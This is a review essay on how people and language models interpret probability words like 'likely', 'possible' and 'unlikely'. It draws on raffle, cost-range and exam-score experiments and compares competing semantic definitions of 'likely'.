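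Larger experiments confirmed the difference but also found an effect on percentages. *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases* (Windschitl and Krizan, 2005) tested 168 students and then another 301. In one set of raffles, the student always had 17 of 55 tickets. Five rivals held the other 38, split 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7 or 19, 5, 5, 5 and 4, or a single rival held them all. Students either gave a percentage in steps of five or clicked on a line from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The researchers scored both kinds of answer from 0 to 20.

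In the second experiment, both groups received the same instructions to be as accurate as possible. Replacing evenly matched rivals with a single one lowered the average by 4.2 points on the line and by 1.4 points on the percentage scale. The 1.4-point drop equals about 7 percentage points, so asking for numbers reduced the effect by two thirds but did not eliminate it.

Without a time limit, students also took longer to give a percentage (an average of 13.7 seconds per raffle) than to click on the line (8.4 seconds). Those who answered faster tended to show a larger effect. These results fit Windschitl and Wells's view that asking for a number reminds people that there is a correct answer and a rule for finding it, while asking for words lets them rely on a quick impression. A time limit of a few seconds also tended to increase the effect, but in each experiment it did so reliably on only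 one of two measures.

These replications all come from Windschitl's group at the University of Iowa, which mostly used raffles and tested psychology students. They are good evidence that the effect is reliable in that setting, but weaker evidence about diagnoses or elections, where people can't work out the probabilities by counting tickets. Evidence from other researchers includes Teigen's work and a 1993 study by Gonzalez and Frenck-Mestre, which Windschitl and Young cite as showing that people are similarly sensitive to how support is distributed.

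### Does the word change its meaning, or do people feel more certain?

Suppose a student picks "slightly likely" when she holds the most tickets and "as likely as unlikely" when a rival holds 52. She may feel equally certain in both cases but use "likely" partly to mean "ahead of the others", so that the word's meaning depends on the rivals. Or she may use the phrases the same way both times but feel more confident when she is ahead. Ratings in words cannot distinguish these two explanations.

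Responses that contain no probability word are more informative. The hurricane maps changed how concerned students were, and Kirk Way's seven places changed which raffle they chose. Both results can be explained without any change in the meaning of "likely".

Windschitl and Chambers designed an experiment to separate changes in certainty from changes in how people use a scale. Students read questions such as which dinner American children named as their favorite in a survey, with pizza and hamburger as the options. Some lists also included weak options, such as eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. One group said how much of an imaginary $5 they would bet on an option such as pizza, and another group gave its probability as a percentage. The average bet rose from $3.36 to $3.77 when the list included the weak options. The average probability was 67% without them and 69% with them, which is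 not a reliable difference. Adding weak options also raised bets in a second experiment with new questions.

Overall, the evidence favors a change in how certain people feel, since a change in word meaning alone would not explain any of the three results. But each study has a weakness. Some students may have avoided Kirk Way because his seven places seemed unfair. The bets involved no real money, and the betting experiments added weak rivals instead of rearranging strong ones.

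The change is mainly in people's feelings, since their stated beliefs about the probability change much less. Asking people to state these beliefs can also affect their choices. In a second experiment by Windschitl, students who first gave percentages made choices more consistent with the rule that when one outcome becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely.

The meaning of "likely" may also change. To test this, a researcher could ask the same people to bet real money on various outcomes and to say which ones are likely. If they called a leading outcome likely more often than a trailing one on which they had bet the same amount, how certain they felt would not fully explain their choice of word. This would show only how speakers use the word, so a separate test would be needed for how listeners interpret it.

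## Which values of a quantity do people call likely?

Unlike raffle players and cookies, costs and durations have a natural order, so a value can lie in the middle of the possibilities or at the edge. In an earlier experiment, people called a C grade "probable" on an exam where only 40 of 100 candidates got one. Teigen and colleagues saw two possible explanations in which "probable" keeps its usual meaning. Participants may have settled for the most probable grade because no grade had a probability above one half, or they may have taken a C to stand for all middling grades. In their 2022 paper, the researchers therefore let some participants draw a "likely" range as wide as they wanted, and asked others whether given ranges were likely. The six studies had 2,228 participants in total.

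### Drawing a likely range

In the first three studies, participants saw a graph of the possible costs of the Norwegian road project described in the first section. They completed the sentence "Likely costs will be between ... million and ... million" as they thought the project's experts would, and then gave the probability they thought the experts would assign to that range. Other participants did the same for "most likely" costs. Someone who takes "likely" to mean at least 60 percent should give a wide range, while the range for "most likely" costs could be as narrow as the peak of the curve.

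| Graph | Width of "likely" range | Width of "most likely" range | Stated probability, "likely" | Stated probability, "most likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve (Study 1) | £44.8 million | £45.2 million | 62% | 66% |
| Bars (Study 2) | £45.0 million | £37.6 million | 69% | 71% |
| Bars with percentages (Study 3A) | £35.5 million | £35.8 million | 54% | 48% |
| Bars with percentages, same people for both phrases (Study 3B) | £35.3 million | £24.1 million | 57% | 53% |

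In the first three rows, a different group of people answered for each phrase, and none of the differences between the phrases is statistically significant. The average "likely" range in Study 1 ran from about £87 million to £132 million. On a bell curve that fits the project's own estimates, this range contains only about half of the probability.

The bars in Study 2 were each £10 million wide. Most participants chose one, three or five bars around the middle. These ranges hold about 15, 42 and 65 percent of the distribution, but participants gave all three about the same probability. Only the estimates for five bars were roughly right. Of the ranges participants chose, 98 percent included the middle value of £105 million.

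In Study 3, each bar had its percentage printed above it, so participants could find the probability of a range by adding the percentages. Of the 43 people in Study 3A who chose only the middle bar as the "likely" costs, 10 stated its printed probability of about 16 percent, and most stated more than 50 percent. Of the 47 who chose the three middle bars, 11 gave the correct total of about 45 percent. People who did better on a short test of reading graphs did not draw wider "likely" ranges.

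In Study 3B by Teigen and colleagues, 59 percent of the participants who answered for both "likely" and "most likely" drew a wider range for "likely", and 20 percent drew a narrower one. These results seem to contradict the researchers' claim that few of them distinguished the two phrases, which is their reason for arguing that "likely" is not simply short for "most likely". Most people evidently know that "likely" should cover more, but the average "likely" range was only slightly wider than the three middle bars, which together held 46 percent.

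### The middle against the tails

The ranges that people drew almost always surrounded the peak, so they were central and contained the most frequent values. For Study 4a, the researchers chose ranges that had similar probabilities but lay in different parts of the graph. About half of the 187 participants judged whether each range was "likely" or "not likely", and the rest estimated its probability.

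| Costs | Actual probability | Participants who said "likely" | Average estimate (other group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than £80 million | 17.3% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| £90–120 million | 42.1% | 94.8% | 56.5% |
| £100–110 million | 15.0% | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| More than £130 million | 18.0% | 28.1% | 36.7% |

On the absolute reading, none of the four ranges is likely, but no participant answered that way. The most common pattern, given by 57 percent of participants, was to call both middle ranges likely and both tails not likely, as the typicality reading predicts. The narrow middle range was the least probable of the four, yet three times as many participants called it likely as called either tail likely.

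Participants could answer only "likely" or "not likely", and "not likely" usually means "unlikely" in everyday English. Some may have thought that neither answer suited the narrow middle range and picked "likely" as the less misleading one. This could have inflated the 87.5 percent figure, but it doesn't explain why most participants called tails of about the same probability "not likely".

Study 5 used ratings instead of a forced choice, and its tails were much larger. The 369 British participants saw similar bars, now labeled as centimeters of sea-level rise or as infections with a new variant of COVID-19. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each of three ranges was likely. In one version, the middle range held 15 percent and each tail about 42 percent. Participants still agreed most strongly that the middle range was likely. For sea level, its average rating was 4.20, against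 3.38 for the lower tail and 3.52 for the upper one. For infections, the ratings were 3.98, 3.05 and 3.45.

This is the best evidence for the typicality reading, because each tail was almost three times as probable as the middle. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, concludes that outcomes are likely when they are typical and central, regardless of how much of the distribution they cover. "Regardless" is a little too strong, because the middle's advantage was larger in the other version of Study 5, where the middle held 42 percent of the distribution and each tail about 29. Participants also did not reject the big tails, whose average ratings were all slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

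The wording of the ranges may also have affected people's answers. The middle ranges had two ends, as in "between 100 and 109 cm", while the tails had only one, as in "less than 100 cm". In a 2022 review, Teigen points out that "less than 200" people suggests a shortfall, while "more than 100" suggests a crowd. People may therefore have objected to what "less than 100 cm is likely" implies about the sea rather than to the probability. Researchers could test this by describing the lower tail as "between 40 and 99 cm".

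### An upper tail that most people called probable

One result fits the typicality reading poorly. In Study 4b, 72 first-year psychology students in Norway saw the cost graph and judged whether each of three ranges was "probable" or "not probable". The Norwegian word was *sannsynlig*, which covers both "likely" and "probable". As expected, 75 percent called the narrow middle range probable, although it held only 15 percent of the distribution. But 72 percent also called the upper tail probable, which covered costs above £120 million and held 29 percent of the distribution. Only 44 percent called the lower tail probable, although it was almost as large as the upper one.

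Teigen and colleagues suggest that the students expected the road to go over budget, as large public projects often do. If so, the students were judging the road and not just the graph. However, Study 4a was about the same road, and only 28 percent of its participants called the upper tail likely. The upper tail was smaller in that study, the participants came from an online panel, and they answered in English, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A larger share of participants called the lower tail likely in Study 4b than in 4a, where that tail was smaller, which could mean that people give some weight to how much probability a range contains.

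### Lopsided scores and unordered countries

In Study 6, the researchers used a lopsided graph so that the most frequent value differed from the median. The 477 participants resembled the UK population in gender, age and ethnicity. Half saw the exam scores of 100 students, where the most common score was 7 and the median was 6. The other half saw the question bank from the first section, in which the same bars stood for countries in alphabetical order.

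| Outcome | Actual probability | Called likely (scores) | Called likely (countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 7, or the United Kingdom | 25% | 65.1% | 89.0% |
| Score of 6, or Russia | 20% | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| Scores of 1 to 4, or Canada, France, Germany and Italy | 25% | 20.4% | 39.6% |

A score from 1 to 4 was exactly as probable as a score of 7, but far fewer people called it likely. Sixty-two percent called both 6 and 7 likely, so the word can apply to several typical values at once. About two thirds of participants answered three questions about the graph correctly, and their judgments were no different from those of the others, so misreading the graph is not a good explanation for these judgments.

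The results for countries are harder to explain by typicality. Countries have no middle, yet people called the United Kingdom and Russia likely far more often than the group of four. Both have more questions than most other countries. The researchers had not predicted that people would call countries likely more often than scores. They suggest that nothing rules out an outcome that comes from a random draw, whereas an exam score depends on what the student knows. Teigen explains the equiprobability effect in a similar way.

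### Which rivals do people compare?

In Studies 4a, 4b and 5, most participants favored a middle range that was less probable than every other range in the questions. This rules out the explanation that they took "likely" to mean more probable than the other ranges they were judging.

The comparative reading explains the answers better if people compare the bars of the graph instead. The tallest bars in their respective graphs are those for £100–110 million, 100–109 cm, a score of 7, and the United Kingdom. Participants may have called a range likely if it contained the tallest bar, no matter how the question grouped the others. But more than 70 percent of participants also called the outcome with the second-tallest bar likely, both when it was a score of 6 and when it was Russia. To fit these answers, "likely" would have to mean something looser, such as "more probable than most of the others".

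Typicality and the comparison of bars make the same predictions for all the symmetric graphs. They would make different predictions for a graph with two peaks and a dip between them, because the central value is rare there. Juanchich and colleagues used U-shaped graphs in 2013, but only for the words "possible" and "certain".

When people can name only one value, they clearly prefer the peak to the median. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, showed 84 people lopsided graphs of how long laptop batteries last and how much jeans shrink in the wash. Participants completed a prediction by choosing a phrase and a value from lists. For batteries, 70 percent chose the most frequent value and 16 percent the median, although the two values had similar probabilities (27 and 23 percent). For jeans, the figures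 were 63 and 12 percent. These percentages cover all the phrases, but "likely" and "most likely" made up almost half of the phrases chosen, so people seem to accept the median as likely but consider the peak a better example.

### Low probabilities, high numbers

People call a range likely when it holds 15 percent of the distribution, and then say its probability is 50 to 70 percent. Teigen and colleagues describe this as a double standard, because people use one standard to decide which outcomes are "likely" and another to translate the word into a number.

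Part of the inconsistency may come from the questions. In the first three studies, participants had to say what probability the experts meant by "likely" costs. This sounds like a request to define "likely", which people usually define as 60 or 70 percent. Juanchich and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people who have just called an outcome likely may conclude that its probability must be high. They proposed asking for the probability first.

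Study 4a already comes close to that test. The participants who estimated probabilities had not labeled any range as likely, but they still gave the narrow middle range 55 percent on average, so the choice of word cannot be the whole explanation. Teigen and colleagues also suggest that a request for a percentage makes people think of only two possibilities, that the cost falls in the range or that it doesn't. In their account, people forget how many other ranges there are, and their estimates rise toward the high numbers that suit a likely event with two outcomes.

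If people treat each range as a separate yes-or-no question, their answers need not add up to 100 percent. In Study 5 they usually didn't, even though the three ranges covered every possibility and did not overlap:

| Forecast | Lower tail | Middle | Upper tail | Sum of average estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level, narrow middle | 48.5% | 49.7% | 45.5% | 143.7% |
| Infections, narrow middle | 40.3% | 42.0% | 43.8% | 126.1% |
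| Sea level, wide middle | 47.2% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 155.4% |
| Infections, wide middle | 37.8% | 52.8% | 39.9% | 130.5% |

Only 26 percent of participants gave estimates that added up properly. Earlier studies found the same with other sets of outcomes, unless the researchers told people to make the total 100. The estimates in Study 4a are also inconsistent between ranges. The range of £100–110 million lies inside £90–120 million and holds about a third as much probability, but the average estimates for the two differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

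People can read a graph correctly and still overestimate a probability. In another of their 2023 experiments, Juanchich and colleagues asked 225 people to predict a range of battery lives, give its probability, and then say how many of the 145 batteries in the graph had lasted that long. Participants who chose only the tallest bar were almost exactly right about the number of batteries, but the probabilities they gave were on average 38 percentage points too high. They apparently did not treat the share of past batteries as the probability for the next one.

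### What listeners don't see

Nearly everyone in these studies could see the whole distribution, which is unusual in real life. Two groups in Teigen and colleagues' experiments read only that experts considered a certain cost range likely. In Study 1, the range was £100–120 million, and participants put its probability at 73 percent on average, compared with about 23 percent on the road project's curve. In Study 2, the range was £90–120 million, and the average estimate was 71 percent, compared with about 42 percent on the curve.

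The graphs may also have made the peak unusually prominent. It is unknown whether people would choose equally narrow ranges without a graph, such as when they have only a rough sense of what a road might cost.

Most participants were members of the public from online panels, and in every study except the last, around 70 percent or more of those who reported their gender were women. Cost engineers and climate scientists might use "likely" differently. But neither education nor skill in reading graphs made a consistent difference, so there is little reason to think the results depend on ignorance of statistics.

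### "Possible", "certain" and "unlikely"

People use other probability words for the ends of a distribution instead of the middle. In his 2025 lecture, Teigen described a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When he asked a class to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ...", about 80 percent wrote $1,000. He then asked what it was "almost impossible" to win, and they again wrote $1,000.

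Researchers call this preference for the highest or lowest values the extremity effect. Juanchich and colleagues studied it in 2013 with graphs of battery life, jeans shrinkage and weight loss on a diet. In their first experiment, the highest and lowest values were both rare, but between 73 and 77 percent of participants completed "it is possible" with the highest value, and between 76 and 80 percent completed "it is certain" with the lowest.

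With "certain", most participants added "at least" to the lowest value, which makes sense because a battery is certain to last at least 1.5 hours if none in the test lasted less. With "possible", most added "up to", so they were describing the limit of what could happen. Yet people can greatly overestimate how probable that limit is. In an earlier study of sea-level rise that Juanchich and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper, participants called a rise of 45 cm possible and then put its chance at 50 percent, although its probability in the distribution was only 10 percent.

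When the graph rose steadily, so that the highest value was the most common, 78 percent of choices for "possible" went to that value, so rarity does not explain why people choose these values. Frequency has some influence, though. On a U-shaped graph where the lowest value was the most common, only 54 percent of choices for "possible" went to the highest value and 39 percent to the lowest.

The effect depends on both an ordered quantity and a probability word. When the outcomes were categories, such as the color of a car, 84 percent of choices for "possible" were the most common category. When the sentence contained "around a 50% chance" instead of a word, 92 percent of choices were values between the extremes.

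People can even call a value "unlikely" when it lies outside the distribution they were shown. Participants who saw batteries lasting from 1.5 to 3.5 hours said that 4 hours was unlikely. In studies where people translate probability words into numbers, "unlikely" stands for a probability of around 20 percent. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, found the same effect for geological hazards, among people at all levels of skill with numbers. An earlier conference paper, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, reports that people preferred high values both when "unlikely" appeared alone and when it was combined with a number.

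### Do people generally prefer extreme values?

One explanation of the extremity effect is that people find the best and worst cases more worth mentioning than the middle. The other is that only certain words lead people to extreme values. Researchers had supplied the words in the earlier experiments, so in 2023 Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British adults fill in both the phrase and the value. About a quarter of the answers made no sense and were excluded. Only 15 percent of the rest contained an extreme value. "Likely" was the most common phrase, and most people predicted the middle value, which was also the most frequent. On average, they estimated its probability at 64 percent, about twice the true figure.

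The pattern was similar when participants chose from lists. In the experiment with lopsided graphs, nine people used "possible", "certain" or "unlikely" for the batteries, and four of them chose an extreme value. Only one of the other 75 did. These numbers are small, but they support the view that the extremity effect comes from particular words.

Juanchich and colleagues also considered whether people's high probabilities might be correct. If "likely to last 2.5 hours" means "at least 2.5 hours", its probability is high. They asked 91 people what a speaker would mean by such a sentence. For batteries, 70 percent chose "about 2.5 hours", 21 percent "at least" and 9 percent "at most". For jeans, 84 percent chose "about". The researchers treat "about" as referring to the stated value alone, but "about 2.5 hours" could well include a battery that lasts 2 hours and 20 minutes, so some of the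 apparent overestimation may come from people having a slightly wider range in mind than the researchers assumed.

When participants could choose a range, their ranges held on average 69 percent of the distribution for batteries and 75 percent for jeans. But individual choices varied widely: about a third of participants chose the entire distribution, and about a quarter chose only the tallest bar. Participants also picked their own phrases, and only about a quarter picked "likely". So although the averages seem to fit the standard meaning of "likely", unlike the narrower ranges in the road studies, they provide little evidence of how people use that word.

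The value people name also depends on the listener's interests. In an earlier experiment, participants had to say how much a flat could bring in or cost in rent. They usually named the highest price to someone who wanted to let a flat, and the lowest to someone who wanted to rent one.

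## Can one definition of "likely" explain these judgments?

A definition of "likely" has to settle when a sentence such as "the cause is likely to be A" is true. Let p be the probability of the focal outcome. Four definitions are worth comparing:

| Definition | An outcome is likely if | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | p > 1/2 | absolute |
| Leader | p > q for the probability q of every rival | comparative |
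| Context threshold | p > θ, where θ varies with the context, for example 1/n when there are n outcomes | absolute in form, but rivals can affect θ |
| Peak | a ≤ m ≤ b, where the outcome is the range from a to b and m is the most probable value | typicality |

### From rankings to thresholds

*Probability and implicatures* (Santorio and Romoli, 2017) describes the linguist Angelika Kratzer's influential theory of words such as "might" and "likely", which ranks possible situations by how well they fit normal expectations instead of assigning them probabilities. An outcome is likely if, for every situation in which it doesn't happen, there is a higher-ranked one in which it does. This absurdly implies that if heads is as likely as tails, heads is also as likely as anything else, including that 2 + 2 = 4. Theories that measure likelihood by probability avoid this problem and also explain phrases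 such as "very likely" and "80% likely".

Seth Yalcin proposed such a theory in *Probability Operators* (2010). According to Santorio and Romoli, he officially adopts the majority definition, which puts the threshold at one half, but he also discusses evidence that context can raise or lower it. In his abstract, listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'probability operators'*, he also writes that "probably" and "likely" are sensitive to whichever contrasts are salient.

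Daniel Lassiter lets the threshold depend on context. Klecha's *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals* gives the definition from Lassiter's *Measurement and Modality* (2011) as p ≥ s, where s is a standard that the context supplies. "Likely" then works like "tall", whose standard is higher for a basketball player than for a child. Lassiter's later book *Graded Modality* (2017) extends the approach. According to a passage quoted in Corfield's reading notes, *Lassiter, Graded Modality*, the strategy is to start with words that clearly come in degrees, such as "likely", "certain" and "good", and use them to uncover the structure of auxiliary verbs such as "must".

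Some evidence suggests that words for "likely" do not mean at least 50 percent in every language. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* (2022) compares 4,400 answers from speakers of five languages, who used arrays of icons to show the probability they thought each phrase expressed. The averages for the French, German, Mandarin and Arabic counterparts of "likely", "probable" and "probably" were lower than for the English words, and some were below 50 percent. Translation may partly explain this, because a word used to translate "likely" can be somewhat weaker.

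In a corpus of spoken American English, Klecha found that 32 percent of 8,402 uses of "likely" came with "more", "most" or "less", compared with an average of 14 percent for six ordinary adjectives such as "tall" and "important". This could mean that comparison is central to the word. But since speakers often make the comparison explicit, they may mean something else when they leave out "more" or "most".

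### A threshold that falls as outcomes are added

If the threshold θ can take any value, the context-threshold definition can fit any judgment of a single outcome, so it needs a rule for how context determines θ. *Talking about probability* derives such a rule from which threshold would make "probable" most useful.

In its model, a speaker either calls an outcome probable or stays silent. The listener starts out considering every way of distributing probability over the n outcomes equally plausible. After silence, the listener's estimate for the outcome is 1/n. After "probable", it is the average of all the values above the threshold:

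θ + (1 − θ)/n

The speaker loses nothing if this estimate is at least as high as their own probability. If it is lower, the loss is the square of the shortfall. The best θ is the one with the smallest average loss, which works out as

θ = (1/n + k) / (1 + k), where k = √[2(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n(n − 1))]

| Number of outcomes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Best threshold | 63% | 47% | 37% | 31% |

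The assumption that a speaker faces no penalty for overstating a probability matters little, though it may seem odd. If overstatement and understatement were penalized equally, the best threshold would be 2/(n + 1), which gives 67, 50, 40 and 33 percent for n = 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Diagnosis A from the first section has a probability of 35 percent and four rivals, so it just passes the threshold of 31 percent. If the doctor merges the two rarest diagnoses, four outcomes remain and the threshold rises to 37 percent. A then no longer counts as likely, although its probability and its lead over B have not changed.

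The researchers tested the model on 425 people, who read about a game show with two to five candidates. The host put 100 balls labeled with the candidates' names in an urn and drew one to pick the winner. The candidates other than A had equal or nearly equal numbers of balls. Participants judged whether sentences such as "The winner is probably candidate A" were true.

When A had 40 balls, more people accepted "probably" as the number of candidates grew. The researchers predicted the answers by assuming that people tend toward the best threshold but don't always use it. These predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the data, compared with 0.88 for a threshold of 1/n.

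However, the experiment cannot show that people respond to the number of candidates. When A has 40 balls, its strongest rival has 60 if there are two candidates, but 30, 20 or 15 if there are three, four or five. Participants may have compared A only with its strongest rival, as Windschitl and Wells propose. Their raffle separates the two explanations because both versions had six players and only the distribution of tickets changed.

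### Three cases

The raffle, the narrow middle range from the sea-level forecast, and the second most common exam score each test the definitions differently. The exam had eight possible scores, so a threshold of 1/n is 12.5 percent.

| | Raffle: 23.9%, strongest rival with 15 or 52 tickets | Middle range: 15% between two tails of about 42% | Score of 6: 20%, behind 25% for a score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
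| What people answered | More likely against 15 | Middle more likely than either tail | Likely, according to 72% |
| Majority | Not likely either time: wrong | Not likely: wrong | Not likely: wrong |
| Leader | Likely only against 15: right | Not likely against the tails: wrong; likely against single bars: right | Not likely: wrong |
| Context threshold of 1/n | Likely both times: wrong | Not likely, but both tails are: wrong | Likely: right |
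| Peak | No answer, since players have no order | Likely: right | Not likely: wrong |

No definition explains all three judgments. The leader definition does best if people compare single bars. But even in the raffle it correctly predicts only the direction, because ratings in similar raffles did not jump when a rival took the lead.

Changing the rule for θ would not make the context threshold fit these judgments. In the road-cost study by Teigen and colleagues, most participants called the narrow middle range likely but not a slightly more probable tail. Any threshold low enough to include the middle range would also include that tail. The theory could fit both judgments only if θ changed between questions about the same graph, and it would then have to predict those changes.

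A looser version of the peak definition does better. Let h be the average height of the bars that an outcome covers, and H the height of the tallest bar. An outcome is likely if

h ≥ k·H

With k set to 0.6, the middle range passes because it is the tallest bar. The score of 6 passes because its ratio to the tallest bar is 0.8, and scores of 1 to 4 fail because theirs is 0.25. If each raffle player counts as a bar, a player with 21 tickets passes when the strongest rival has 15, but fails when that rival has 52, because the ratio is then 0.4.

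The rule gives the right answer in all three cases, but k was chosen to fit them. The rule also doesn't count "between £0 and £200 million" as likely, because most of the bars in that range are low, even though the statement is almost certain to be true. Adding "or p is high" would fix this, but the result would be two definitions joined by "or".

### "Likely A, but probably not A"

If the threshold for "likely" is below one half, several incompatible outcomes can be likely at once, and an outcome can be likely even when its negation is more probable. Both results look like mistakes.

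The evidence suggests that people call several outcomes likely even when only one of them can happen. Most participants in the exam study called both 6 and 7 likely, although no student can get both scores. With a threshold of 1/n, up to n − 1 outcomes can be likely, while the majority and leader definitions allow only one. But even the 1/n threshold seems too strict when all the outcomes have equal chances. None of them is then above 1/n, yet Teigen found that people may call each of them probable.

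The conflict with the negation is more serious. With a threshold of 31 percent, any outcome with a probability between 31 and 69 percent counts as likely, and so does its negation. A doctor could then truthfully tell a patient, "It's likely that you have A, but you probably don't." This sounds contradictory, or as if the doctor had changed their mind halfway through.

Linguists often treat such reactions as evidence about meaning. Santorio and Romoli, for example, argue that "extremely likely" implies "almost certain" because it is awkward to call something "extremely likely, but not almost certain". Yalcin (2007) discusses sentences such as "It is raining and it might not be raining", which sound contradictory even after "suppose that", whereas "Suppose it is raining and I don't know it" is fine. "Suppose that A is likely but probably not true" also seems contradictory, which suggests that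 "likely" and "probably not true" conflict in meaning, rather than just being odd to assert together.

If so, the leader and peak definitions also have this problem, because a leading or central outcome can easily have a probability below one half. Only the majority definition rules the sentence out in every context, but it gives the wrong result for all three cases in the table.

A defender of context thresholds can reply that "probably not A" draws attention to just two possibilities, A and not A. The threshold then rises to 63 percent, and A is no longer likely. But this reply works only if listeners apply one threshold to the whole sentence. If they consider five outcomes for "likely A" and two for "probably not A", both halves are true. A's probability of 35 percent is above the five-outcome threshold of 31 percent, and the 65 percent probability of not A is above the two-outcome threshold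 of 63 percent.

Some wordings seem to allow such a switch. "Of the five, A is the likely one, but it's probably one of the others" sounds much better, perhaps because "of the five" and "the likely one" make the comparison clear. Researchers could test these intuitions by showing people the five probabilities and asking some about each half of the sentence separately and others about the whole. If people accepted both halves but rejected the whole, the threshold would seem to depend on what else the sentence mentions.

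### Can conversation explain the rest?

Perhaps "likely" always means "more probable than not", and the other judgments come from what speakers and listeners expect of each other. *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty* (Herbstritt and Franke, 2018) gives the example "The next ball is probably red", which suggests that red is not certain, because a speaker who was certain would have said so. In the paper's model, "probably" literally means that the probability is above a threshold, and listeners infer the rest by considering what else the speaker could have said.

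An inference like this adds information to a true statement but cannot make a false one true. On the majority definition, "the likely cost is £100–110 million" is false, because the range has a probability of 15 percent. If that definition is right, people must tolerate the statement because it is useful, just as they accept "it's three o'clock" at two minutes past three.

A narrow best guess is useful because, among all ranges £10 million wide, the one at the peak has the highest probability, so a speaker who wants to be that precise should choose it. This explains why people draw "likely" ranges around the middle and pay little attention to how much probability those ranges contain. It would also explain why "likely A, but probably not A" sounds contradictory. "It's three o'clock, but it isn't three o'clock" sounds wrong for the same reason, however relaxed people are about the time.

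Other results are harder to explain this way. Most people called a score of 6 likely even when 7 was more common and therefore the better guess. Randy, who cleans most of the classrooms, is the best guess whoever cleans the rest, but people rated him as more likely when no other cleaner had a large share. Participants in the game-show experiment also judged whether sentences were true, not whether they were useful, although people may find it hard to separate the two.

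People who had to give only a probability also greatly overestimated the chance that costs would fall in the narrow middle range. A speaker's wish to be informative could explain a loose use of "likely", but not these overestimates.

Herbstritt and Franke also raise a complication for all four definitions, which treat p as known. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and blue balls, and someone draws eight, five of them red. Herbstritt and Franke consider it natural to say that the next ball "might" be red, but not that it "will probably" be. If 50 of 80 drawn balls are red, "will probably be red" sounds better, although the share of red is 62.5 percent both times. The larger sample guarantees that at least half of the 100 balls are red, while the smaller one does not. A speaker who says "likely" may therefore need some confidence in the probability itself.

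### Switching between partitions

People may also use the same definition but divide the possible outcomes differently. *Investigating the Language of Uncertainty* (Herbstritt, 2020) gives the example of an event with a 45 percent chance, which is more probable than any one of many small alternatives but less probable than a single alternative that combines them.

Fox and Rottenstreich showed in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) that the wording of a question can affect which partition people use. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week encourages them to consider two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. Asking for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday encourages them to consider all seven days. People's estimates were biased toward 1/2 with the two-way wording and toward 1/7 with the seven-way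 wording. A simple formula for this bias is

estimate = (1 − λ)·p + λ/n

where λ, from 0 to 1, is the weight people give to equal shares.

The formula can test the suggestion by Teigen and colleagues that people think of only two possibilities when they give a percentage. The sea-level estimates fit this suggestion well, since the averages for the narrow middle range and both large tails were all close to 50%, an equal split between two possibilities.

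The formula does not fit the road-cost estimates. With two possibilities, it can never raise an estimate from 15 percent to more than 50, but the average estimate for the middle range, £100–110 million, was 55 percent. Costs below £80 million had a probability of 17.3 percent and an average estimate of 30.6 percent, which implies a λ of about 0.4. The same λ would raise the estimate for the middle range to only about 29 percent. Switching partitions may inflate people's estimates in general, but something else must also raise their estimates for the middle range.

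Fox and Rottenstreich studied numerical estimates, so applying their idea to "likely" is an extrapolation. If people's threshold for the word depends on how many outcomes they have in mind, the effect could be large. The game-show researchers tested no more than five candidates because they suspected that people simplify larger sets. In a tournament of 32 teams, a favorite with an 18 percent chance of winning is likely by a wide margin, because the best threshold for 32 outcomes is about 6 percent. But a fan who thinks only of three contenders and "everyone else" has four outcomes in mind, which raises the threshold to 37 percent, far above the favorite's chance.

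## What numbers do language models attach to probability words?

Researchers run translation studies on language models much like the ones psychologists run on people. The prompt contains a probability word, and the model answers with a number. Large models' numbers are usually close to people's average answers, but they can change with the sentence around the word, the language of the prompt, and whether the model itself treats the sentence as true.

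### A word without a sentence

The newest and broadest of these studies, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, covers 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model eleven expressions, ten times each, and asked it to estimate the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen. They then compared the average estimates with the averages Mosteller and Youtz had compiled for people.

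The models' average numbers ranked the words in the same order as people's, and were almost exactly 0 for "impossible", 50 for "even chance" and 100 for "certain". Models gave most other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. The sums for opposite words show how much higher. If "likely" meant 80 percent and "unlikely" 20, for example, their sum would be 100.

| Pair | Sum of averages, models | Sum of averages, people |
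|---|---|---|
| "impossible" and "certain" | 99.9 | 98 |
| "very unlikely" and "very likely" | 95.7 | 93 |
| "improbable" and "probable" | 91.3 | 84 |
| "unlikely" and "likely" | 95.7 | 85 |

The models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to almost 11 points more than people's, or about 5 points more per word. According to the abstract, the words that models overrate are negative ones such as "unlikely", but the results barely support this distinction. The upward shift was only 2.1 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, which is at the edge of statistical significance. When models also had to explain their answers, the difference was not significant.

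The largest gap between models and people is for "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. Some people take the word to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about 50 percent, so the average of 37 doesn't represent either group well. The students tested by Juanchich and colleagues averaged 53, which is close to the models' average. The prompt may also have pushed answers toward the middle, since it describes 50 as "equally likely to happen or not (a coin flip)". The researchers used only one wording of the scale, so they could not check this.

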